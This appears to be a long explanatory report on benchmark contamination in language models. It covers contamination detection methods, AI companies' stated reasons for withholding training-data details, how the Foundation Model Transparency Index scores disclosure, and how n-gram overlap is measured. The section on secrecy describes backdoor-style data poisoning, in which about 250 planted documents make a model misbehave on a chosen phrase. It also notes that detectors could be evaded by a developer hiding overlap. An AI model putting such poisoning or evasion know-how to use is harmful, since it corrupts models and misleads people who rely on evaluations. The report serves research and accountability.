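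The first method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares a suspect set of questions with a similar set that the model has definitely not seen. It worked well when the two sets were alike. But with real benchmarks, researchers usually have to compare the published training questions with the published test questions, and these can differ in style or difficulty. The method wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, at all three model sizes. It also missed the MedQA training questions in every medical model tested.

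Another method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, generates its own comparison text, but a benchmark is usually too small for this. With 2,000 documents per set, the generated text was so easy to tell from the real text that the difference hid any sign of training, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. With far more text to learn from, it was right in 23.

The third method, CoDeC, first shows the model a few other items from the same dataset. This usually helps the model with unfamiliar material and can hurt its performance on material it has memorized. In the CoDeC paper's tests on Pythia, the method indicated exposure for every set, including the half that the model had not trained on.

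For OLMo 2, the right answer was usually that the model had not trained on the set, so always answering "no" would have been right on 15 of the 18 questions. LLM Dataset Inference was right on 12 and CoDeC on 9. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference could be run on only 15 of the questions, because one set was too small for it. It was right on 13 of those, compared with 12 for always answering "no".

Lau and colleagues report much more favorable results. Their method needs only the model's next word, not its probabilities, at 16 chosen points in each document, with and without related documents placed before it. On 11 open models, a dataset from the training data scored higher than one from outside it about 95% of the time, and CoDeC did equally well.

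Lau and colleagues mostly distinguished older collections that the models had trained on from newer ones that they had not, but these collections differ in many ways besides whether the models had seen them. Zarzecki and colleagues often asked instead whether a model had seen one part of a benchmark but not another. Readers of a benchmark score need to know this, because developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's training questions.

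Lau and colleagues also tried their method on five commercial models. The method requires a model to continue a text, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead, so their results were unusable. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the method did not clearly separate texts they had probably seen from texts written in 2026. Lau and colleagues expect the signal to shrink as models improve, because a very capable model often predicts the next word correctly whether or not it has seen the text. The method also requires researchers to write the start of a model's reply, which some providers no longer allow.

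*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that existing contamination detectors are fragile on models that reason in writing before they answer. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer that wanted to hide overlap could defeat black-box detection.

### What these methods add to a developer's report

Zhang and colleagues see these methods as complements to reporting, and each can show something that a developer's report cannot. A private test shows how a model does on questions its developer has never seen, even if the developer discloses nothing. A new test does the same until the next round of training, and comparing its results with those on older questions can expose memorization, as it did for GPT-4 on Codeforces. When a model recites a canary string, it shows that marked documents got past the developer's filters, regardless of what the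 system card says. The ordering test can contradict a claim of zero overlap, and its risk of error is known. A recited answer identifies a specific question the model has seen.

None of these methods can supply the figures the proposal asks for. If a developer reports that 4% of a test was in its training data, a strong result from the ordering test would be a reason to doubt the figure, but a weak result wouldn't confirm it, because the ordering test can miss single copies and paraphrases. Outsiders also can't use any of these methods to reliably sort a test's questions into seen and unseen, which a clean-subset score requires.

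Detection also depends on some developers disclosing their training data. Zarzecki and colleagues could count the false alarms on OLMo 2 only because its developer had published what the model trained on. They conclude that clear records of training data are still the most reliable basis for claims about a benchmark score, with statistical detection as supporting evidence.

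## Developers' reasons for keeping training data closed

Most developers keep their training data records private, though clear records may be the best basis for judging a benchmark score. In 2025, Google, Anthropic and Amazon each explained why in the transparency reports that Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index team collected. Twenty of the index's 100 questions are about training data, and one is about train-test overlap.

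### What the companies said

Google gave the most detailed reasons. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, it warned that detailed reporting on training data could help attackers with data poisoning, which means planting text where a developer will collect it so that the model learns something harmful. Google called such detail "a roadmap for attackers to reconstruct, infer or manipulate the training data". It cited security on five of the 20 data questions. On four others, including those about the amount of data and its mix of languages, it declined to answer and gave no reason.

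Google withheld figures on computing power because it feared that competitors could combine them with the model's architecture and a summary of its training data to get an idea of Google's "proprietary approach". It also feared that attackers could use the same details to reverse-engineer the model and find weaknesses.

The index team, not Anthropic, drafted Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, and Anthropic replied to the draft. Anthropic usually replied that the information was proprietary and was withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It used the same words about the size of its training data, the energy used in training and the model's weights. It added that naming the sources of its licensed data would not necessarily make its development more responsible.

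Amazon mostly just said that it does not disclose details of its training data. Its full answer to one question in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* was "We do not disclose our training dataset list." It mentioned a licensing agreement with the New York Times but did not make clear whether it had others.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* counted how often each company responded in these ways.

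| Company and model | Questions on which it said it does not disclose | Main reason given on training data | Answer on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 30 of 100 | Poisoning and privacy attacks | Describes its filtering, with no figure |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 27 of 100, of which 13 on data | Competitive advantage and intellectual property | "Not disclosed" |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 33 of 100 | None | "Not disclosed" |

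None of the three companies gave a reason for withholding overlap figures. The reasons they did give were in answers about other topics, mostly the sources and contents of the data, and don't necessarily apply to overlap figures.

### Three kinds of disclosure

A developer could release the data, publish a summary of where it came from, or publish an overlap percentage for each test. A summary might name the largest datasets and the companies that licensed text to the developer. An overlap report can be as short as the index's sample answer, which has four tests, a percentage for each (1.6% for the programming test HumanEval, for instance), and a link to the method.

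The reasons for secrecy apply very unevenly to these three. The table includes some reasons that the companies did not stress but a developer could reasonably raise.

| Reason | Against releasing the data | Against a summary of sources | Against an overlap percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Moderate | Moderate if it names unusual sources | None |
| Trade secrets | Strong | Depends on the detail | Very weak |
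| Privacy | Strong | Very weak | None |
| License terms | Strong for licensed data | Weak, unless a contract forbids naming the source | None |
| Cost of searching the data | None | None | Moderate for small developers |
| Copyright suits | Strong | Strong | Weak, with exceptions |

Google is right that poisoning is a danger. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when its input contains a chosen phrase, and an attacker who knows which sites a developer collects from knows where to put them. But anyone can guess that developers use Wikipedia, GitHub and the big public web crawls, so a summary that named only those would give an attacker little help. An attacker would gain more from learning of an obscure site that the developer relies on and will collect from again. Releasing the data also helps security by letting outsiders look for poisoned documents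 that the developer missed. Publishing only a train-test overlap percentage would not show an attacker where to plant text.

Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold the data, because preparing it is expensive. IBM told the index team that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. A competitor that could download the processed data would save most of that $4 million. A competitor would learn much less from a summary such as "web text, code and licensed news", but the exact proportions could be valuable if the developer had found them by training many trial models.

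Amazon has since published a training data summary for a later model, Nova 2 Lite, but still held back detail. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave it a C+ for transparency in its assessment, *Nova 2 Lite*, and noted that the summary had no explicit list of the large public datasets.

An overlap percentage would reveal hardly any trade secrets, though it could embarrass a company. Google had already disclosed the more technical half of the information requested for the index. It told Stanford CRFM that it filtered out test questions by matching n-grams, looking for text with a similar meaning, and using models, and it left out only the amount of overlap.

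Privacy is a serious reason not to release training data, but it hardly counts against the alternatives to release. Web text contains personal information, and Anthropic also trains on data from users who agreed to that use but not to letting the public read their conversations. Anthropic can disclose its use of such data without exposing anyone, and already does.

License terms are another reason for keeping training data closed. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM says it doesn't distribute its training data to the public because it has to respect the licenses. It does name the four suppliers it licenses data from, and it withheld its payment terms with only one, Webhose, because their contract forbids disclosure. IBM still received the index's point for that question, as does any company that a contract prevents from answering. Anthropic received no point on the same question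 because it had not said that a contract prevented it from answering.

The work required is the only objection that applies to overlap percentages but not to the other two disclosures. IBM trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens (word fragments), or nearly 50 terabytes of text at about four characters per token. Searching that much text for every question on a dozen tests takes a lot of work. But Google and Anthropic already search their data to remove test questions, so they would have to do little more than count the matches. The objection is stronger for a small developer with no such filter, though Writer did the search.

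### Copyright lawsuits

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* names copyright litigation as a general reason for developers to say little about training data, but none of the three companies mentions lawsuits in its answers about that data.

An author who wants to sue needs grounds for claiming that the company copied the book, and a list of training sources can supply them. In 2023 Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed Books3, a collection of books copied from a pirate site, among its sources. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper in their complaint. US law also lets the owners of registered works claim damages for each work, so a longer list of titles can increase the total damages. Secrecy makes cases harder to start, although a court can order a company to hand over records once a case is under way.

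In late 2026, US law on AI training was still unsettled. The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025. Both found fair use, which allows some copying without permission, though one said copying for AI training will often be illegal. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from its competitor Westlaw. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle whether training generative AI is fair use.

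Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors, which won final approval in July 2026, is especially relevant to publishing a list of data sources because it resolved claims about Anthropic's use of pirated copies. Those claims were separate from whether training is fair use. Even if courts eventually rule that training on copyrighted books is legal, a developer could still pay heavily for where it got them.

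Legal risk gives companies a strong motive for secrecy, whatever reasons they state. It is a much weaker argument that secrecy benefits anyone else, since authors have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a company copied their books. But where disclosure is voluntary, a company facing a billion-dollar legal risk is unlikely to publish its list of sources, though it has much less to fear from reporting what percentage of a test set appears in its training data.

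### What an overlap percentage can confirm

A train-test overlap report reveals much less than the training data itself, but it still reveals something. Suppose a reading test consists of 500 passages from one publisher's novels. The publisher would learn from an overlap figure of 100% that every passage was in the training data, and from a figure of 4% that 20 of them were, though not which 20.

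OpenAI has already published such a figure, 39% for the LSAT, which gave the exam's copyright owner some reason to think GPT-4 had trained on its material. The evidence was fairly weak, because short matching snippets can be stock phrases. Even a genuine match may come from a web page that quotes a paragraph, so it doesn't show that the developer copied the whole work.

The risk would be greater if developers had to report overlap for any test anyone proposed. A publisher could then present a novel as a benchmark, ask for the overlap figure and learn whether the novel was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' proposal avoids this because developers choose which scores to report. A developer can also publish a clean-subset score without listing the questions that matched the training data.

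### IBM and the developers that release everything

IBM answered the same 100 questions very differently, earning all 34 points for the index's upstream indicators, which cover the data, computing power and money that go into a model. It named its five largest public datasets, gave the share of each language and allowed an outside auditor to see the data. IBM doesn't release its full training data, but IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes how it released the recipe for GneissWeb, the 10-trillion-token dataset at the core of its models. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has since released annotations that give direct access to the data.

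This openness already helps people judge IBM's scores. One of its five largest public sources is DCLM-baseline, where Xu and colleagues found more than a quarter of the MMLU questions they sampled. Readers therefore know that IBM had to deal with MMLU questions in its source data, but not how many remained after IBM filtered it.

Google could fairly reply that IBM had less to lose. A model that cost $10 million involves fewer valuable trade secrets than a frontier model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the developers whose models are thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. IBM's example therefore doesn't prove that Google could publish its training data without helping its competitors.

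IBM's customers are different too. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know about the training data, and IBM advertises its openness to such buyers. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has little use for a list of datasets. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the index also classes Amazon as a company that sells mainly to businesses, and Amazon refused more often than Google or Anthropic.

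IBM also chose data that is easier to disclose. It told Stanford CRFM that it removes code without a permissive license and blocks sites known for pirated material. It earned five of its 20 points on data by reporting that it used no customer prompts and no new human-written data. Anthropic uses both, so it would have to explain far more to earn the same five points.

That makes the comparison less fair, but companies choose their data. If a developer that avoids pirate sites has little to lose by disclosing its data, then other developers are partly responsible for what they stand to lose. IBM didn't avoid copyright risk altogether, because DCLM-baseline is filtered web text and most web pages are copyrighted.

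EleutherAI and AI2, which released all their training data for Pythia and OLMo, are even less like Google, because they are nonprofits and don't depend on selling access to a model. Their example shows that a developer can release all its data and keep operating, but not that it can also stay ahead of commercial competitors.

Meta, Alibaba and Apple are better comparisons for publishing overlap percentages. All three are large companies with competitors and lawyers, and they passed Zhang and colleagues' audit without releasing their training data.

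No company earned the index's point for train-test overlap in 2025. Commercial secrecy also can't explain why IBM missed it, because IBM had already named its data sources and had very little left to protect.

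## The case for scoring companies in public, and how the index does it

IBM and other developers may publish no overlap figures because they lack a reason to produce them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers mainly at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley, is meant to give companies a reason to disclose more by scoring them in public.

### Why a score might change what companies do

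Without a definition of transparency, a company could pass off almost any blog post about its training data as openness. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) expect the index to help by setting concrete targets. One target in the 2025 edition is to publish the size of the training data to one significant figure, which a company either has or has not done.

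They also expect the index to help employees who already want their company to disclose more. An employee who wants to publish an overlap figure may have to persuade managers and lawyers, and can point to a specific question the company is failing. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies developed internal processes for answering the previous year's questions.

Comparison with rivals adds pressure to disclose. For 96 of the 100 questions in 2024, at least one developer earned the point, so a company that refused to answer one of those had to explain why another company could. This doesn't work for train-test overlap, because no company earned that point in 2025 and one that publishes nothing doesn't fall behind its rivals. The index team suspects that the largest companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top, which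 would give them little reason to be the first to report overlap.

The scores also let customers, investors and journalists put pressure on companies without reading a hundred pages of documentation. Stanford CRFM lists the New York Times, Reuters and Politico among the outlets that covered the first edition. The team also wants to influence the law. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) describes its aim as progress "via industry standards and regulatory intervention". The team says the first edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress.

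### Two earlier cases of public scoring

It's hard to prove that a ranking changed a company's behavior, because companies rarely explain their decisions and usually face several pressures at once. Bommasani and colleagues draw on two studies of earlier efforts.

The first is Kogen's 2022 study of Ranking Digital Rights, which in 2018 ranked 26 of the world's largest technology and telecommunications companies on their privacy and free-expression policies. Kogen read the organization's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others. Kogen concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies and that campaigners could use it effectively. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how a ranking affects decisions inside a company, but they can't show what the company would have done without it.

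The second study, by Raji and Buolamwini, has a comparison group. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru had reported that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year after the original tests, Raji and Buolamwini retested those three systems and added two from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had reduced their disparities considerably, while Amazon's and Kairos's were about as large as those of the first three had been a year earlier.

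If the whole industry had been improving at the same rate, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too, so the result is decent evidence that the first audit made a difference. But the comparison covers only five companies, and nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in the first year, so they may have started further behind. The audit also exposed one embarrassing fault in each product, whereas the index adds up 100 disclosures, so a company can do respectably overall while failing the question on overlap. Zhang and colleagues' audit is closer to the face recognition case because it marked each developer on overlap alone. Three of the 24 developers they contacted responded with enough information to pass.

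### How the 2025 edition worked

The team used the same questions in the first two editions, then revised them for 2025. It kept nine unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Outside researchers and a five-member advisory board reviewed them.

| Domain | Questions | Subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Data, computing power, training methods, cost | How much did the model cost to build? |
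| Model | 30 | Properties, access, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release | How much of each test was in the training data? |
| Downstream | 36 | Usage, impact, monitoring, policies, accountability | Is there a policy to protect whistleblowers? |

In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to take part. Seven agreed to write their own transparency reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Each chose a flagship model in consultation with the team and had four weeks to answer, or up to six with an extension. The team wrote reports for six more companies it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

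The others received no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the team it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The option to decline weakens the pressure on companies somewhat, since one that expects a bad result can decline and hope the team doesn't score it anyway.

The team wrote six of the reports itself by searching the companies' websites, papers and code repositories. It also built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to run the same search, with up to ten web queries per question. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 questions per company, but on eight it missed information that people had found. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so the team checked everything the agent found, and people decided all the scores.

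Two team members then scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions (100 questions for each of 13 companies). Some of that agreement is luck. The average score at this stage was about 31 out of 100, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The actual figure is about three-quarters of the way from 57% to 100%, which suggests that the rules were fairly clear but doesn't show whether they were the right rules.

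The scorers settled the other 138 cases by discussion, an average of between ten and eleven per company. A small difference in scores, such as Google's 41 and Amazon's 39, may therefore depend on how those discussions went.

Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond. Many followed up with emails and video meetings. On average, companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers on 18.9 questions and gained 9.7 points, so a final score reflects both what a company had already published and what it would reveal when asked. The companies checked the final reports before the team released them.

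### From a disclosure to a point

In each report, Stanford CRFM prints the question, the scoring rule, the company's disclosure and the scorers' reason together, so readers can follow each decision. One question in Anthropic's report is about web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. To earn the point, a company must name its crawler and explain how websites can opt out, including whether the crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit.

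The team found that the Claude 4 system card described a general-purpose crawler that follows robots.txt but did not name it. Anthropic's help pages gave instructions for blocking the crawler and a contact address containing its name, ClaudeBot. The scorers awarded the point because they had both the name and the details on robots.txt.

Anthropic did less well on disclosing who provided its computing power. It had publicly named Google Cloud as its cloud provider and Amazon Web Services as its main training partner, but told the team that the split between them was confidential. The scorers gave no point because they could not tell which company's machines had trained Claude Opus 4. Readers of the report learn quite a lot from that answer, but it gets the same score as no answer.

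### The question on overlap

Question 46, on train-test overlap, was new in 2025. A company must measure and publish "the overlap between the training set and the dataset used to evaluate model capabilities". It must give the overlap "with every capability evaluation for which the developer reports results" and describe its general method, such as how it matched n-grams.

The index's question is close to the proposal from Zhang and colleagues. Klyman, Bommasani and Percy Liang worked on both the index and the proposal, so the question shouldn't count as independent support for the proposal.

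The index's rule is stricter than the audit about how many tests a company must cover. Alibaba and OpenAI passed the audit with figures for only some of the tests they reported, which would not earn the index's point. The rule also doesn't mention open training data, which was enough on its own to pass the audit. The rule is as lenient as the audit about the quality of the search, since it accepts any method the company describes and doesn't require clean-subset scores.

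Requiring full coverage prevents a company from leaving out its most embarrassing test. But a company that has covered 13 of its 14 tests gets no credit, and the easiest way to earn the point may be to stop reporting the fourteenth score. Anthropic objected to all-or-nothing scoring on another question, which required companies to disclose a model's inputs, outputs, components, size and architecture. It had disclosed some of these and argued that the team should either award the point or split the question, but the team gave it zero.

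The reward is also small. Searching trillions of words for the questions on a dozen tests earns one point, the same as publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies had done. A company that wanted to raise its score with little effort would leave train-test overlap until near the end.

### The critique from EleutherAI

The first edition appeared in October 2023. Later that month, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index measured how thoroughly a company documents a commercial product, not how open its model is. They published the critique on the blog of EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind Pythia. They acknowledged an interest, since all of them had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open research model the index had scored, or belonged to institutions involved in it.

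One complaint was that the index gave every question one point, so subjects with more questions counted for more. The critics calculated that releasing a model's weights earned one point that a closed model could not get, and releasing its data earned two, so the two things researchers care about most made up 3% of the total. GPT-4 still received half the points for methods and basic model facts, although in the critics' view OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model.

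The redesign didn't fix this. Open weights are still worth one point. Two other questions cover outside access to the training data and whether the company describes the data well enough for others to replicate it, but a company can earn the access point by naming a single outside organization that can see the data.

A fair defense of equal weights is that any alternative requires somebody to decide how much an overlap figure should count relative to a carbon figure, and customers, copyright holders and researchers would all give different answers. The index's public repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index, contains the scores on individual questions, so anyone who cares mainly about data can rank companies on the data questions alone. But most people who see the index in a newspaper will see only the total.

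The critics' more serious complaint was that companies could win points with paperwork. They cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it, and predicted that large companies would hire staff to write a document for every question. Small research groups could not afford to do this, however open their models were.

The team made some of the scoring rules stricter. A company could previously earn a point by listing vague capabilities such as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in post-training. To get credit for a reproducible test, it has to release the code and prompts. The team also gave companies a sample answer to each question, and IBM copied the format almost every time. The samples make answers easier to compare, but they also show companies the minimum they need to write.

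To earn the overlap point, a company needs an overlap figure for every test, so paperwork alone isn't enough. A careless search could miss some of the overlap and produce a figure that is too low and makes the company look better than it should.

The critics also thought it absurd to judge a research project by the standards of a paid service. By their count, more than ten questions made no sense for BLOOM-Z, including ones about the market sectors of its users, whom nobody was tracking. The 2025 paper describes the index as a measure of AI companies, and the team added questions about the companies themselves, such as how they organize their staff. In doing so, the team largely accepted the critics' description of what the index measures. It still excludes nonprofit and academic developers, so readers can't use the ranking to compare Google's disclosures with those of AI2, which releases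 everything.

The critique contained several smaller complaints, with mixed results:

| Complaint in 2023 | What happened by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Scorers missed information in BLOOM-Z's published paper | Companies write their own reports or can correct the team's |
| Companies that rent computers may not know their energy use | They can earn the point by explaining what they don't know and why |
| A question on government inquiries gave zero to developers that had received none | The team dropped it |
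| Readers couldn't see how much scores changed after companies objected | The team gives the average change and the largest, 19 points for AI21 Labs |
| Disagreements between scorers should appear as error bars | The team gives the number of disagreements, but the scores have no error bars |
| A question on detecting AI-written text could encourage companies to promote tools that don't work | A similar question remains |

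The team also asked Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, to review the 2025 questions before it used them.

### Points for information a company doesn't have

A company that rents its computers may be unable to find out how much electricity they used, and it seems unfair to call that secrecy. The team now gives credit on energy use when a company says it lacks the information and names the party that holds it, much as it does when a contract forbids disclosure.

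This can be useful, because a reader who wants the energy figure then knows to ask the cloud provider. But the reader still doesn't have the figure, and the total score doesn't show that it's missing. The company Writer earned all five points on usage data after disclosing that it lacked key information from the businesses that deploy its models. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

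A company can earn the point on data workers by stating their pay, location and protections, or by stating that it is not aware of these practices. Anthropic described the protections but not the pay, and got zero. A company that had never asked its suppliers could have earned the point by saying it didn't know. The index would be more informative if it marked such answers separately, as "not known" or "contract forbids", and left them out of the total.

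The overlap rule has no such exception, and most developers wouldn't need one because they hold their own training data. But a company that builds on someone else's model can search the data it added and may have no access to the rest.

### The authors' ties

Several members of the team have worked for companies that the index scores. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024. Kevin Klyman, one of the leads, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team states that all scores were final by then and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's work. The team's timeline shows that the last stage of scoring ran from September to December, though that stage also included checking the reports with companies and writing the paper.

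Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which the index doesn't score. Together AI passed the overlap audit that Liang co-wrote, but it passed by releasing its training data, which left little room for favoritism.

The concern that Stanford's partnerships bias the scores is harder to dismiss. The center that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM came first in 2025 with the highest score in the index's history. The team says these relationships did not affect the scoring. Google finished far below IBM, which is some evidence against a general bias towards partners.

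Bommasani was also one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act. The index compares companies that signed the code with those that didn't, and the team aligned its data questions with the EU's template for summarizing training data. This lets companies prepare similar information once for both. But the index is not an independent check on whether the EU chose the right things to ask for, because Bommasani helped shape both the index and the EU's code.

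The team disclosed all these ties in its paper. It also published the evidence and reasoning behind individual scores, so anyone who suspects the team favored IBM can check IBM's report for points that another company would not have received.

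## Can overlap be measured well enough to report?

A company can earn the index's point for train-test overlap using any method it describes. The choice of method matters because reasonable methods don't all give similar results. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, OpenAI reported an overlap of about 1% for GPT-4. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 0.7%, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 41%. Some of the gap may be real, since the three companies trained on different data. But they also measured overlap in different ways, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is real.

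### Counting matching n-grams

Most developers that publish an overlap figure look for n-grams (runs of n words or tokens) that appear in both the test and the training data. They usually first convert both texts to lower case and remove punctuation, so that small formatting differences don't hide a copy. A program then lists every n-gram in each test question. A question of k tokens has k − n + 1 of them. The test is small enough to fit in memory, so the program stores all its n-grams in a lookup table, goes through the training data once, and marks every n-gram it finds in the table.

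Zhang and colleagues surveyed the methods behind seven language models, where n was most often 13, and found three ways to turn the marks into a score for each question. Let N(x) be the set of n-grams in a question x, and N(D) the set of n-grams in the training data. The scores are

binary overlap = 1 if N(x) and N(D) share any n-gram, otherwise 0

Jaccard overlap = |N(x) ∩ N(D)| / |N(x)|

token overlap = (tokens of x that lie in a matching n-gram) / (all tokens of x)

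Their example sentence, "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics", has 12 words and therefore ten 3-grams. Suppose the training data contains three of these: "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how".

| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | At least one 3-gram matches |
| Jaccard | 3/10 | Three of the ten 3-grams match |
| Token | 7/12 | The matches cover seven words, counting "is" and "a" once each |

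(The usual Jaccard index divides by everything in either set. Here that would include every n-gram in the training data, and all scores would be close to zero.)

A developer still needs a rule for turning these scores into the percentage of the test that overlaps. Zhang and colleagues call overlap "possible" if a question has any match, and "likely" if matches cover at least 80% of the tokens in both the question and the answer. Their example sentence would count as possible but not likely overlap. A search for 13-grams would miss it even if the training data contained an exact copy, because it has only 12 words.

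### What the developers did

The five companies that passed Zhang and colleagues' audit without releasing their data used five different procedures.

| Model | What the developer looked for | Data it searched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Any of three random 50-character snippets of a question | Pretraining |
| Llama 3.1 | 8-grams that cover more than a set share of a question's tokens | Pretraining |
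| Qwen2 | Any shared 13-gram | Pretraining and post-training |
| Apple Intelligence | Shared runs of 4 to 13 tokens, so as to remove the documents | Training data, before use |
| Palmyra X V3 | Shared n-grams, found with a script from Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining and instruction tuning |

OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols, then searched the training data for three random snippets from each question. This always finds a complete copy of a question, but it finds a partial copy only if one of the snippets happens to come from the copied part. If the training data contains a tenth of the possible snippets from a long question, the chance that at least one of the three matches is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. For most benchmarks, OpenAI also checked only 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Its figure of about 0.6% for MMLU is therefore based on about six matches, and with so few, sampling error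 alone means the true figure could be anywhere between roughly 0.2% and 1.3%.

OpenAI had measured overlap differently for its earlier models. For GPT-2, it reported the percentage of a test's 8-grams that appeared in the training data, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). For GPT-3, it flagged any question that shared at least one n-gram with the training data, with n between 8 and 13. Readers therefore can't compare overlap even between OpenAI's own models.

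Meta set each test's threshold by the estimated effect on scores, so its percentages don't simply measure how much of a test was in the data. Meta reports 1% for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, but notes that lower thresholds flagged much more of it without any sign that the matches had raised scores. Meta's table has a dash instead of a percentage for HumanEval and MMLU because so many questions matched that Meta could not produce a usable estimate.

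Alibaba used one rule to clean its training data and another to report overlap. It removed a training text if the text shared at least 13 tokens with a test question in the same order, with gaps allowed, and those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two. A long web page that shared only one 13-token phrase with a 40-token question therefore stayed in, because the rule required 24 shared tokens. For its published figures, Alibaba counted any question that shared 13 consecutive tokens with the training data. It reported 75% overlap for HumanEval this way, but said that most of the flagged items across its tests were false positives, such as common code snippets.

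Apple filtered its training data but published no overlap percentages. The filter ignored any n-gram that appeared 1,000 or more times. This exempts stock phrases, but in principle it also exempts a test question that people have copied a thousand times.

Writer's result is hard to compare with the others because its headline figure, 13 of 27, counts tests instead of questions. Several of the 13 tests consist largely of news articles, book passages or facts from Wikipedia, so overlap with them is to be expected for any model trained on web text.

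### Why the percentages can't be compared

The reports of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba cover some of the same tests.

| Test | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 25% | No usable figure | 75.0% |
| MATH | Not reported | 1% | 31.7% |
| GSM8K | About 1% | 41% | 0.7% |
| MMLU | About 0.6% | No usable figure | 11.2% |

Meta's figure is far above Alibaba's on GSM8K but far below it on MATH, so readers can't correct for the difference by assuming that one company is consistently stricter.

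Measured overlap can vary widely with the method, even on the same data. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, compares one set of training data with MMLU in four ways. Exact matching flagged 0.13% of the benchmark and n-gram matching 0.06%. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, flagged 21.34%, and a version of this method that used a language model flagged 1.0%.

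Two accurate overlap figures for the same test can differ widely just because they use different values of n. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes an Armenian model that answered all 50 questions on a science test correctly, so its developers checked for overlap. None of the questions shared an 8-gram with the science and math training data, but 15 (30%) shared a 5-gram. The matches covered at most 5.9% of any question's 5-grams, so they were probably ordinary scientific phrases.

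Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four n-gram measures on 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training data they could search. They judged each measure by whether the model did better on the full test than on the questions the measure left unflagged. No measure was best everywhere, but the most reliable was the length of the longest single match as a share of the question. In the 12-word example, this is at most 4/12, for "this is a fake". The token measure gives 7/12 because it also counts fragments that may come from unrelated documents.

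Singh and colleagues also found that overlap measurements miss important cases when n is above 8 or when text that appears only once in the training data is ignored. The first finding counts against 13-grams, which most developers use and which Zhang and colleagues chose for their script. A universal threshold also looks unlikely, because the best one for the trivia benchmark TriviaQA ranged from 0.13 to 0.23 across four sizes of Meta's first Llama model.

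Judging a measure by its link to scores makes sense if the aim is to correct them. But the link doesn't show how much of a test was in the data, and it may appear only because easy questions happen to contain more common phrases. There can also be no link even when overlap does raise scores. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) sorted test questions with the rule Meta had used for Llama 2. The model scored about the same in every category, although other experiments in the paper had shown that overlap raised its scores.

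A single company's figure can still be useful. A developer that applies the same method to each new model can show whether overlap is rising, and readers who know the method can judge what it would miss. But ranking companies by overlap would require using the same method for all of them.

### Matches that mean little

Zhang and colleagues compared various tests with The Pile, a public training dataset from EleutherAI, and examined the text that matched.

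| Type of overlap | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked question | A sum that begins 2 − 4 + 6 − 8 | MATH |
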